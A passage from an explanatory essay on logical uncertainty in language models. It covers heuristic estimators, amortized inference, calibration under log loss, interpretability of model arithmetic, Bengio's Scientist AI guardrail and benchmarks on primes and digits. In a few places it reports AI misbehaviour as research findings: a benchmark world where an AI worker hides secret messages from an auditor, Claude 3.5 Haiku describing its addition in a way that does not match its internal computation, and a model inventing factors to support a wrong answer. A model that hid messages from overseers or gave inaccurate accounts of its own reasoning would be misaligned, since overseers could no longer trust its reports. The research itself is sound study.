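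- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If the arguments give no reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The irrelevance and independence properties are still informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

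An estimator can easily satisfy some of these properties and fail others. One example is an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and always guesses the midpoint. If A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them, this estimator gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four estimates add up to 2, but the products add up to 1 because exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0. The estimator therefore fails linearity.

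Another simple estimator predicts how often a logic circuit outputs 1 on random inputs by treating the inputs to every gate as independent. On one small circuit, it gives 30/64 instead of the correct 16/64 because two of the gates share an input. A more elaborate version can be given advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

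*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Given no arguments, the estimator assigns each digit a value of 4.5, so its estimate of the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

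Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. Iterated estimation requires that, for any smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Before reading the proof about √101, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90. If the digit turns out to be d, the later estimate will be 85.5 + d, which averages 90 over the ten possible digits. This is the martingale property again, but here it holds exactly for every set of arguments, whereas a logical inductor only approaches it in the limit.

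An estimator can satisfy this equation and still handle arguments badly. Suppose it adjusts only half as much as it should and moves to 90 + (d − 4.5)/2. Its expected later estimate is still 90, but on average the new estimate is too low when d is above 4.5 and too high when d is below 4.5. Anyone who knows d can therefore predict the direction of the average error.

Error orthogonality rules this out. Informally, the error left after considering all the arguments in Π should be uncorrelated with any estimate based on some of them. In symbols, for any quantity X and any Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

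G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

With X as the digit of √101, the estimator that reacts fully gets 0 here. The one that reacts by half gets 4.125.

Both requirements turned out to be hard to use. An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning its current estimate of Y, without getting any better at handling arguments. The equations also concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, so they don't determine what the estimate should be for any simple expression.

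To avoid this, the 2024 paper instead required that errors average out over a known distribution of problems. But combining even two arguments under this requirement can be computationally hard. For one natural problem about products of random variables, finding the best weighted sum of two estimates is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, for which no fast method is known. Approximate weights are feasible to compute in some cases.

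The approach gave absurd answers to a second problem, estimating the permanent of a table of numbers. The permanent of a 2 × 2 table is the product of one diagonal plus the product of the other. With 20 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row, it is 21. Different independence assumptions give estimates of 21 from the row totals, 21 from the column totals and about 66 from the grand total. The best weighted combination, fitted to tables of normally distributed numbers, gives about −24, although a table of positive numbers cannot have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate gives about 7. This is positive, but such multiplicative combinations do not make the errors average out as required. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed.

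### ARC's work since 2025

Nobody has announced an estimator with all of these properties. Christiano and colleagues knew of none with the original six, and the 2024 paper still calls the heuristic estimator hypothetical. In 2025 ARC turned to the more concrete goal of matching the accuracy of random sampling, which *Competing with sampling* describes. Given a function such as a neural network, the estimator must find the function's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same length of time. It must also be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it never assumes unexamined cases resemble the ones it has examined. ARC has no formal definition of this term.

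An example with prime factors shows how such an estimator differs from sampling. Suppose each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd, and we want to estimate the average score. If 1,000 of the scores add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's mechanistic estimate is calculated as if the other scores average 0, which gives 40/2³⁰, or almost exactly 0. If the scores behave like coin flips, the typical error is about 0.03 for sampling and 0.00003 for the mechanistic estimate.

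The same policy can look perverse. Suppose a crude argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average of a function of n-bit inputs, and the function then outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. The mechanistic estimate becomes 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give 1. If the inputs were chosen at random, the policy is surely wrong as a rule for credences, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that a thousand random tests are more convincing than a heuristic estimate. ARC has a special reason to set such evidence aside, because it wants to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic that may never appear in tests. A reasoner who wants good credences should use both kinds of evidence.

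ARC reported algorithms that match sampling for several random problems, including the average output of simple neural networks with random weights, though it had not yet published the details. It has since launched a contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks. But random networks have no learned structure to explain, so their estimators need no arguments as input. These results therefore barely address the central task of the 2022 paper, which is to revise an estimate in response to an argument. One ARC researcher wrote in a later overview that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of that type.

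### Showing a language model an extra argument

At least one program provably satisfies the logical induction criterion, but the criterion allows it to assign any probabilities early on. The properties required of a heuristic estimator would apply from its first estimate, but no known program has all of them. An estimator that did could still be miscalibrated, because its estimates depend on which arguments it has received.

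The two standards differ most over arguments that are not proofs. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture merely because it encountered the argument from independence. It would give such arguments weight only after they had made good predictions. By the standard of logical induction, a language model should therefore give each kind of argument the weight that its record justifies. Testing this requires many questions with known answers.

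Some errors in a heuristic estimator can be detected without knowing the true value, even when it is given only one argument. Suppose a model has allowed only for divisibility by 2 and estimates that there are 12,494 twin primes below a million. If a user points out the effect of divisibility by 3, the model should lower its estimate to about 9,370. If the user repeats the point, the estimate should not change. The order of the arguments should not affect the final estimate, and the estimates for the two halves of the range should add up to the estimate for the whole.

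What a language model learned in training complicates the test of whether it revises its estimates. If it has read about twin primes, it may already have allowed for every correction in the table, and then the user's argument shouldn't change its estimate. A failure to revise is evidence against the model only when the argument is new to it, so this test needs quantities that no textbook discusses. The tests of repetition and order don't have this problem.

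A model might pass such tests even if no one has found a formal estimator. Christiano and colleagues accept that a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true may eventually become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to understand what it would have learned.

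## How a trained network can approximate deduction

Training a language model takes far more computation than answering a question with it. Amortized inference means training a network once so that it can return approximate answers quickly, instead of computing each answer from scratch. This may be how a language model can give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims it has neither proved nor refuted.

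The idea comes from research on how people and robots could reason about causes quickly enough to be useful. For example, it is easy to work out a surface's brightness from its colour and the lighting, but hard to work backwards from the brightness, because many combinations of colour and lighting would produce it. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, proposed learning the backwards step. Their method runs a probabilistic model forwards many times and counts how often each cause accompanies each observation. As the number of runs grows, these frequencies converge to the correct conditional probabilities, so a program can look up an answer instead of calculating it.

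With fewer runs, the answers come quickly but may be biased, so Stuhlmüller and colleagues fed them as suggestions to a slower sampling procedure that accepts or rejects each one. They also tried replacing the counts with a regression formula, which can give estimates for combinations that never came up in training. The formula did better than the counts after a little training but worse after a lot, because it could not represent the correct probabilities exactly.

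People seem to reuse inferences too. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, asked 146 volunteers to judge which officers in a small chain of command had defected to the enemy. Each officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior did and 0.3 otherwise. The answer to one question could be used as a step in answering a harder one. When the easier question came first, a person's answer to it predicted their answer to the harder one (correlation 0.28). When the easier question came last, the correlation was −0.11, not significantly different from zero.

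Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman (2016), in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, used neural networks for the learned part of amortized inference, so a new case needed only a quick run through the trained network. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) applies the term to today's models. It describes a short correct answer as the stored result of deliberation during training, whereas a model that writes a long chain of thought spends compute on deliberation at every query. The paper says in a footnote that this is only an analogy, because amortized inference strictly means training a network to approximate a particular probability distribution. For questions with settled answers, though, ordinary training does aim at a particular distribution.

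### Why log loss leads to graded credences

Developers first train a language model to minimise log loss, which is −ln p when the model gave probability p to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 if p was 0.9 and 4.6 if p was 0.01.

Suppose the training text contains many questions of the form "Is N prime?", each followed by the correct answer, for numbers spread evenly around one million. Suppose also that in one pass the network can work out only the size of N and its last digit. It must then give the same probability p to all numbers of about that size with the same last digit. If a share q of them are prime, its average penalty on them is

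−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = q. Training therefore pushes the network's probability towards the frequency of truth among questions it cannot distinguish.

| What the network can work out in one pass | Best credence for a number that passes the checks | Average log loss over all numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7.2% | 0.260 |
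| Size and last digit | 18.1% | 0.189 |
| The same, and divisibility by 3 | 27.1% | 0.156 |
| The same, and divisibility by 7 | 31.7% | 0.143 |
| Every possible divisor | 100% | 0 |

The network can reach 27.1% without a proof or a theory of primes. A logical inductor similarly assigns claims a probability equal to how often such claims are true when no efficient program can find a pattern in them, but the network is limited by what it can compute in one pass. Each further check lowers the loss (last column), so training also favours networks that do more checking, though the gains shrink quickly.

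Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) gives the general result that minimising any such score makes a network's output converge to the true conditional distribution as the number of training examples grows, if the network is flexible enough to represent that distribution.

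The argument applies only to training on log loss. Developers of reasoning models then train them further by rewarding correct answers. This reward is not a proper scoring rule, because a model maximises its expected reward by always giving its single best guess. Such training would push the 27% probability of replying "prime" towards zero.

### Cheap digits and expensive digits

Some parts of a calculation are much easier to get in one pass than others. In 4,731 × 6,258 = 29,606,598, the last digit depends only on 1 × 8, and the first depends mainly on the rough size of the factors. If a network uses only the leading digit of each factor, it can place the product between 24 and 35 million. About 62% of such products begin with 2 and the rest with 3. If the network uses the first two digits of each factor, its credence in 2 should rise to 90%.

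The middle digits require carrying. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the digits of the factors as aᵢ and bⱼ, counting from the right and starting at 0. The digit cₖ of the product and the carry rₖ are then

sₖ = the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k,
cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10,
rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁)/10, rounded down.

For the thousands digit of our product, s₃ is 1×6 + 3×2 + 7×5 + 4×8 = 79. Adding the carry of 7 from the right gives 86, so the digit is 6. That carry depends on six more products, so finding this digit takes ten products. A network that cannot do this calculation should give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, as it should for a far digit of pi.

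Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network on four-digit multiplications, showing it only the final answers. It got fewer than 1% of the products right. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit first, then the third-lowest, and never learned the other four. A twelve-layer network did no better. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) likewise found that a digit's accuracy falls as more partial products overlap at its position.

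But the same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when its training examples at first included the intermediate steps and the researchers gradually removed them. The first layer computes products of pairs of digits and stores them at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieves the relevant ones. The researchers also got perfect accuracy without any written steps by adding a training signal for the running sum.

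The log-loss argument identifies the best credences that a network of a given design could produce, but training may fall well short of them. For example, a network that assigns 10% probability to a middle digit may have a design that could compute that digit.

### How models add

In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic traced the calculations inside a much larger model, the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59, and found a similar division between rough size and last digit. One path estimates the size of the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". A parallel path uses something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

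According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, some models represent numbers as points along a helix in the space of internal activations. This representation would suit both paths, because position along the helix corresponds to a number's size, while rotations with periods such as 10 and 2 correspond to its last digit and to whether it is even. When researchers moved the activations to another number's place on the helix, the model's output changed to match.

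*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) calls the method a "bag of heuristics" and links single neurons to partial rules about the answer. For example, one neuron mainly raises the probability of answers such as 5 and 005, and the paper classifies it as a rule for results between 4 and 6. Rules like this would produce graded credences, because each one makes some answers more likely without determining a single answer.

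Some errors are large, however. When Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, makes a mistake with three-digit numbers, its answer tends to differ from the correct one in a single digit. If that is the hundreds digit, the answer is off by at least 100.

Training can also produce an exact procedure. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network on both addition and subtraction, and it used the copied parts for both. So two models with the same score on addition may have learned different methods, and we should expect the one with the exact procedure to do better on unusual numbers.

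### What one pass cannot do

A network with 100 layers performs at most 100 steps in sequence, one per layer, before it produces a token, but each step can do a huge number of calculations in parallel. This suits multiplication, because the products of digits don't depend on each other. It is harder to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a very large N, and do this 10,000 times. Each squaring needs the previous result, and nobody knows a general shortcut that works without the factors of N. To finish before producing a token, the network would have to fit an average of 100 successive squarings into each layer.

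If it can't, the log-loss argument gives the best credence available in one pass, which would be about 50% for whether the final remainder is even.

A chain of thought removes this particular limit, because the model runs through all its layers again for each token. Writing 10,000 tokens allows up to a million layer-steps in sequence. For our multiplication, the model can write

4,731 × 8 = 37,848
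4,731 × 50 = 236,550, running total 274,398
4,731 × 200 = 946,200, running total 1,220,598
4,731 × 6,000 = 28,386,000, running total 29,606,598.

Each line needs one easy multiplication and one addition. Bai and colleagues used steps in this format in the training that succeeded.

In 2013, Stuhlmüller and colleagues also proposed following a quick learned guess with slower work at run time. Their sampling procedure includes a step that accepts or rejects suggestions, which is guaranteed to correct their bias if it runs for long enough. A chain of thought has no such guarantee. If the second line above contains a mistake, every later total will be wrong unless the model goes back and checks it.

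### Four kinds of error to expect

If a model's credences come from amortized inference, its errors on related questions should be correlated, because many answers depend on the same stored result. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same component to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 whether it is completing a table of astronomical measurements or working out the year a journal volume appeared. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9 in one of the journal examples, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. If training had stored a wrong sum there, all of these answers would have been wrong. A model can therefore be well calibrated across its training questions as a whole but badly wrong about a group of related ones.

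The credences are also likely to be poor far from the training data. A number near one million that is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 has about a 32% chance of being prime. For a number near 10^100, the chance is 1.9%. A network trained only on the smaller numbers is not penalized for answering 32% in both cases. The original counting method would at least reveal the problem, because it gives no frequency for a combination that never occurred, while a neural network returns a number for any input.

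Even on familiar questions, the network may give a worse answer than the best one available to it. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) calls this shortfall the amortization gap. It arises because the network uses the same weights for every case, whereas a slower method could optimise its answer for each case separately.

Finally, this kind of training does not directly require separate answers to be coherent. Suppose that "Is N prime?" leads the network to check the last digit and divisibility by 3, while "Does N have a divisor other than 1 and itself?" leads it to check only the last digit. For a number near one million that passes both checks, the probabilities of "yes" would be 27% and 82%, which add up to 109%. For a nearby number that ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 but is divisible by 3, they would be 0% and 82%. Each question's answers would be perfectly calibrated,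 but a trader could still make a certain profit on every such number.

Training puts some pressure on the network to remove such contradictions, since checking divisibility by 3 for both questions would lower its loss by making its answers to the second more accurate. But a contradiction can easily persist if it barely reduces accuracy or concerns a question that is rare in the training text.

### The rival account

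A sceptic could explain a model's credences more simply. If a model assigns a famous conjecture a probability of 95%, that figure may just reflect the confidence of the mathematicians who have written about it. The model might have assigned the same probability to a false conjecture with the same reputation.

The log-loss argument is compatible with this. Log loss measures how well a model predicts text, so minimizing it trains the model to match how often writers assert a claim in a given context. Where the text is reliably correct, as in an answer key or a record of what programs printed, this can match how often the claim is true. Elsewhere the two frequencies may differ, even if no writer ever makes a mistake. If textbooks discuss as many primes as composites, a network trained on them would learn to give a number near one million a 50% chance of being prime, when 7% would be right for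 a number picked at random in that range.

We can tell the accounts apart by testing the model on claims that nobody has written about. If the model has learned to approximate the calculation, its credence that a new number is prime should drop when the last digit changes from 7 to 8 and stay about the same when the question is reworded. If it repeats how people talk, the wording should matter more.

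Claude 3.5 Haiku seems both to calculate and to repeat what people say. It calculated the sum of 36 and 59, but when asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way, but the explanation doesn't match the calculation traced inside the model. The model's stated confidence in an answer could also repeat what people say, even when the model calculated the answer. This risk is surely greatest for well-known conjectures, because there is so much expert opinion to repeat.

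### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probabilities of statements and pursue no goals of its own. Its training would separate the claim "someone wrote X" from the claim "X is true". A world model generates theories to explain the data and weights them by simplicity and fit. When the data contain a written claim, the claim's truth and the writer's intentions are both possible causes of the writing. A neural network called the inference machine then uses amortized inference to approximate the theories' weighted average prediction, and it can train on any number of examples generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues would use the system for research and as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

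Their case for its safety relies on the training objective having a single best solution, the correct Bayesian probability for each question, which the network should approach with more computation. They call the remaining error "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it without any new data from the world. For mathematical claims, this is logical uncertainty. But the correct Bayesian probability of a theorem, given the axioms, is 1. The guarantee therefore applies to a logically omniscient limit, and we can't use it to judge whether a credence of 27% is a good one for a network that has not reached that limit.

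Bengio and colleagues accept that, at a finite stage, a network's immediate answers are "not always very coherent", and they would let the system generate explanations and proofs before answering. They would also put confidence intervals around its probabilities and make the guardrail stricter when the intervals are wide. The intervals help less if the system has missed a good theory altogether. Since no feasible search can rule this out, they suggest giving the system all the theories that human scientists have proposed.

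Limited computation could also distort the weights of the theories themselves. If a theory's consequences take a lot of computation to work out, the inference machine will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits the data. Bengio and colleagues see this as the reason scientists use chemistry for large molecules, even though quantum physics covers them in principle. Preferring the easier theory makes sense when choosing a tool for prediction, but when judging which theory is true, it penalises theories for being hard to compute.

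An older objection to any AI system that only answers questions is that people act on the answers, so a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. Several different predictions might each come true if the system made them. Bengio and colleagues reply that users can ask for the probability of an event assuming that the answer will have no effect, for example because someone deletes it immediately. They concede that some of the dangers of goal-directed systems could return if users ask for plans of action.

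There is little evidence so far on whether the training would work at scale. The proposal relies partly on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, a method that trains a network to produce each candidate with probability proportional to a score. Bengio and colleagues say researchers have used such methods to infer theories only in narrow domains. In *Proof Flow*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried GFlowNet training on a small language model that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. On 20 theorems kept out of training, the method clearly improved on the original model, but ordinary training on correct proofs did as well or better. Ho and colleagues suspect their computing budget was too small to show the method's advantages.

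## Tests on digits and primes

Digits and primes make good tests of a model's credences because we can find the right answer and also know what credence is sensible for a reasoner that hasn't calculated it. A computer can tell whether a 30-digit number is prime in well under a second, and we can use number theory to work out the sensible credence. Anyone can also generate new numbers that no textbook discusses. Questions about programs are harder to use because nobody knows in general how likely a program is to halt.

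The sensible credence that a far digit of pi has any particular value is 10%, which is also where a logical inductor's price settles if the digits are pseudorandom. The evidence that the ten digits are equally frequent is empirical. *Digits of pi* (Roba and Podnieks, 2025) cites Peter Trueb's count of the first 22.4 trillion decimal digits, in which each digit's frequency was within about 0.00000012 of one tenth, no further than chance would produce. Roba and Podnieks still doubt that the digits behave randomly, because the digits' running total stays above its expected value for most of the first ten billion places. But a running total of random digits also tends to stay on one side for long stretches, and the pattern wouldn't help anyone guess a single remote digit.

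Sometimes the sensible credences are uneven. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) uses a sequence built by repeated exponentiation, whose terms soon become far too large to compute. By Benford's law, a pattern in the leading digits of many fast-growing sequences, the first digit should be 1 about 30.1% of the time (30.1% is the base-10 logarithm of 2). A reasoner passes the test if its quick credences that the first digit is 1 approach this figure. A reasoner that divides its credence evenly among the nine possible digits gives about 11% and fails.

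### The odds that a 30-digit number is prime

Suppose someone picks a 30-digit number at random. Yarmish, Yarmish and Yarmish (2017), in *Finding Large Primes*, use the prime number theorem, which is behind the 1/ln N rule, to estimate the share of k-digit numbers that are prime:

(9k − 10) / (9k(k − 1) ln 10).

For k = 30 this is 1.44%. (A finer approximation gives 1.46%.)

A reasoner can improve on this by looking at the last digit. All primes of this size end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but only 40% of all numbers do, so a number with one of these endings has a chance of being prime that is 2.5 times as high, or 3.6%. Adding up the digits shows whether the number is divisible by 3. Ruling out multiples of 3 removes a third of the remaining numbers and none of the primes, which multiplies the chance by 1.5, to 5.4%. Ruling out divisibility by any further prime p multiplies the chance by p/(p − 1).

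| Divisors ruled out so far | Latest factor | Credence that the number is prime |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.44% |
| 2 and 5 | 5/2 | 3.61% |
| 3 | 3/2 | 5.41% |
| 7 | 7/6 | 6.31% |
| 11 | 11/10 | 6.94% |
| 13 | 13/12 | 7.52% |
| Every prime below 1,000 | | about 18% |
| Every prime below 1,000,000 | | about 35% |

If any check finds a divisor, the credence drops to zero. Before dividing by 7, a reasoner at 5.41% should expect its credence to fall to zero with probability 1/7 and rise to 6.31% with probability 6/7. Its expected credence after the check is therefore still 5.41%, as the martingale property requires.

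Reaching certainty by division alone would be very slow, because the reasoner might have to try every prime up to 10^15, and there are about 30 trillion of them. The Miller–Rabin test is much faster. Each round takes a randomly chosen number and squares it about 100 times, keeping only the remainder on division by N each time. A prime always passes, while a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. Starting from 7.5%, one passed round raises the credence to at least about 25%, and five raise it to about 99%. So 5.4% is the right credence for a reasoner that stops after checking 3, but it would be far too low for one that had written out five rounds of Miller–Rabin and found that N passed them all.

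### GPT-4 and the 500 primes

The best-known experiments on language models and primes used yes-or-no questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. They first tested the models on 500 numbers, all prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and press articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the drop.

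The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model could get a perfect score on this test by always answering "prime". In the AI Snake Oil article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and that GPT-4 had changed its guess without losing any ability.

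Chen and colleagues then expanded their test with 500 composite numbers drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. They asked the models to think step by step. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 mostly answered without steps. Its average reply was 3.9 characters long, down from 638, and it labeled nearly 99% of the numbers composite.

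The March version of GPT-4 scored 84.0% on a balanced set, so it wasn't always giving the same answer, and Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict seems too harsh for it. But scoring 84% takes little arithmetic. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in this range are even or end in 5, so a rule that looks only at the last digit does about as well as GPT-4 did.

| Rule | Score on primes only | Score on half primes, half composites | Score on random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 |
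|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% | 11% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% | 89% |
| "Composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | 84% | 71% |

GPT-4 did more than follow this rule. Chen and colleagues read eight of its March replies and found mostly sound reasoning, with the right conclusion in seven. In another reply, it divided 4,323 by 3 and reported a remainder, although the answer is exactly 1,441. When it was not asked for steps, the March version scored only 59.6%, so writing out the reasoning helped.

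The last column shows how little a yes-or-no answer tells us about credence. Only 11% of the numbers in this range are prime, so "composite" is the best quick guess for a number picked at random. The June version, which always answered "composite", would have been right for 89% of such numbers. A model gives that answer whether its credence in "prime" is 1%, 11% or 45%.

Results also depend on whether the model answers before or after it reasons. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then work through the steps. For 17,077, its steps led to the correct conclusion that the number is prime, but "No" still counted as its answer. A model can also invent support for its first answer. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example with a prompt that required a yes or no first, then a factorization if the answer was no. Asked whether 10,463 is prime, the model answered no and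 gave the factors 103 and 101. Their product is 10,403, and 10,463 is prime. The factor 103 appeared again when the researchers kept the fragments "104", "63" and "prime" but replaced the question with nonsense about a telephone number. This suggests that the model associated those fragments with 103 and had not attempted a division.

These results are now out of date, and they concern numbers small enough for a reasoning model to check completely. We can infer little from them about a current model's credences on a number it can't check.

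### Marbles and simulated memos

Several other studies score models against known probabilities, but most of them use questions about chance. A reasoner with unlimited computing time would still give a probability of 99/197, or 50.3%, to drawing a red marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, whereas it would give 0 or 1 to "this number is prime".

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 models sentences about random draws and compared their next-token probabilities with the correct ones. The tests included 165,000 questions about marbles, 33,600 word problems (such as which of two kinds of tree lightning had struck) and 4,500 questions about drawing a whole number from an interval. Given the bag above, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

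The score measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. With two options, an error of ten percentage points gives a score of about 0.14. On the marble questions, the models scored between 0.30 and 0.55. GPT-4o scored 0.40, which is an average error of 28 points. A rule that always assigns 70% probability to the colour with more marbles scored 0.15. On the word problems, this rule scored 0.17, and no model did better than 0.48.

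The errors followed patterns unrelated to the numbers. For example, when a question listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini favoured purple in all 100 cases, whichever colour had more marbles. Training to follow instructions also concentrated the probabilities much more heavily on one option.

A model can work out that the chance of red is 50.3% and still pick "red" every time because red is slightly more likely, so GPT-4o's probabilities don't show that it believed red was nearly certain. Lovering and colleagues did instruct the chat models to match the numbers, so the models' probabilities were a failure to follow instructions, but a model could fail to imitate a random draw without having a false belief about the bag. In *What Are the Odds?*, Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues (2024) asked models to calculate probabilities and estimate percentiles for stated distributions, and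 found that they could do so to some extent.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models on cases where the uncertainty comes from hidden information. It uses three simulated worlds, about peer review, credit risk and secret messages between AI systems. Because the researchers wrote the rules for these worlds, they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome.

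In the secret-message world, an AI worker files reports under names that include 16 random letters. Half the time it replaces the letter at a certain position with a secret one. Suppose an auditor knows only that the secret letter is between a and h, and sees an h at that position. A letter in that range was certain if the worker hid the secret there, and had a chance of 8/26 otherwise. The probability that the worker hid it is therefore 1/(1 + 8/26), or 76.5%. The models don't know the position and have to infer it from solved examples.

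Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 solved examples and up to 900 new cases in each world. Half of the models were "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing text. The score was the average extra log loss from using a model's probability in place of the exact one, so 0 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest score on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two worlds.

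More examples sometimes made a model worse. In the peer-review world, GPT-5.6 Luna's score worsened from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. Always answering with the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would have scored about 0.36. A decision model called Jev improved from 0.248 to 0.203 over the same range. The effect of extra examples on Luna varied a lot between worlds and between sets of cases, so the size of its decline is uncertain.

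Because the rules are hidden, ProbabilityBench mostly measures how well models learn from examples. Even a reasoner that knew every consequence of its beliefs could not deduce whether the worker hid the secret. But the benchmark's scoring method would suit primes well, because we can compare a credence with the exact frequency of primes among numbers that pass the same checks, so chance outcomes don't add noise to the score.

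When primes are rare, the number found in a small sample depends heavily on chance. Yarmish and colleagues multiplied by 3 instead of 1.5 when they ruled out multiples of 3, so they estimated that 4.3% of their 75-digit numbers would be prime, when the right figure is 2.2%. They then generated 100 such numbers and found five primes, which is closer to the wrong figure. Five or more would turn up about 7% of the time at the correct rate, so 100 numbers were far too few to expose the error.

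### A test on numbers nobody has published

Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model's credences on far digits of pi or on large primes. An early study of arithmetic, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), asked models for their confidence in their own answers to questions such as 952 − 55. The models' uncertainty in these cases is about a fixed fact, but the calculation is short.

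Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues came closest to such a test for pi in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024). They trained a small network of 19 million parameters on true statements about pi's digits, such as "That's an even number", with early positions appearing more often. A low probability for a statement could mean that the network hadn't learned the digit or that many other true statements were possible. To distinguish these cases, they trained the network to predict two independent answers to each question, with the first given as input when it predicted the second.

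Suppose the network gives a statement a probability of 2% at first and 20% after being shown the same statement as another answer. Its confidence that the statement is true is the ratio of the two, 0.1. If the network had already learned the digit, seeing the answer would not have raised the probability, and the ratio would be 1. Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 positions. The share of false statements was usually slightly below what these ratios predicted. So a network's predictions can show which digits it hasn't learned, at least when its training is designed for this. But this network had learned the digits by rote, and the test did not measure how an ordinary language model handles a digit it would have to calculate.

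A test of ordinary models would have to allow for memorised digits. The opening digits of pi appear in countless documents, so a model should give the correct digit a probability near 100% there, and its probability for each digit should approach 10% at later positions. Nobody can check the digit at position 10^100, but giving any digit 60% there would still be unjustified. For questions with checkable answers, a tester could use square roots of random 12-digit numbers. A computer can find the 5,000th decimal digit of such a root almost immediately, and that digit is very unlikely to appear in any training text. A model that gave 90% to one digit each time would have a Brier score of about 0.73 on the digits it picked, compared with 0.09 if it always gave 10%.

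A model could pass this part by answering 10% to every question about digits. The tester should therefore also ask about the leading digits of very large powers, where the sensible credence for a 1 is about 30% by Benford's law.

For primes, the tester should draw 30-digit numbers at random and tell the model so. Otherwise, a model that suspects half the numbers are prime, as in the revised GPT-4 test, can reasonably start from 50%. Famous numbers would spoil the test because a model may have read about them. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) took some of its long primes from Wikipedia. It also included lookalikes such as 2^27 − 1, which resembles the Mersenne primes but is divisible by 7. Lookalikes can show whether a model judges primality by appearance, but the credences in the table above don't apply to them.

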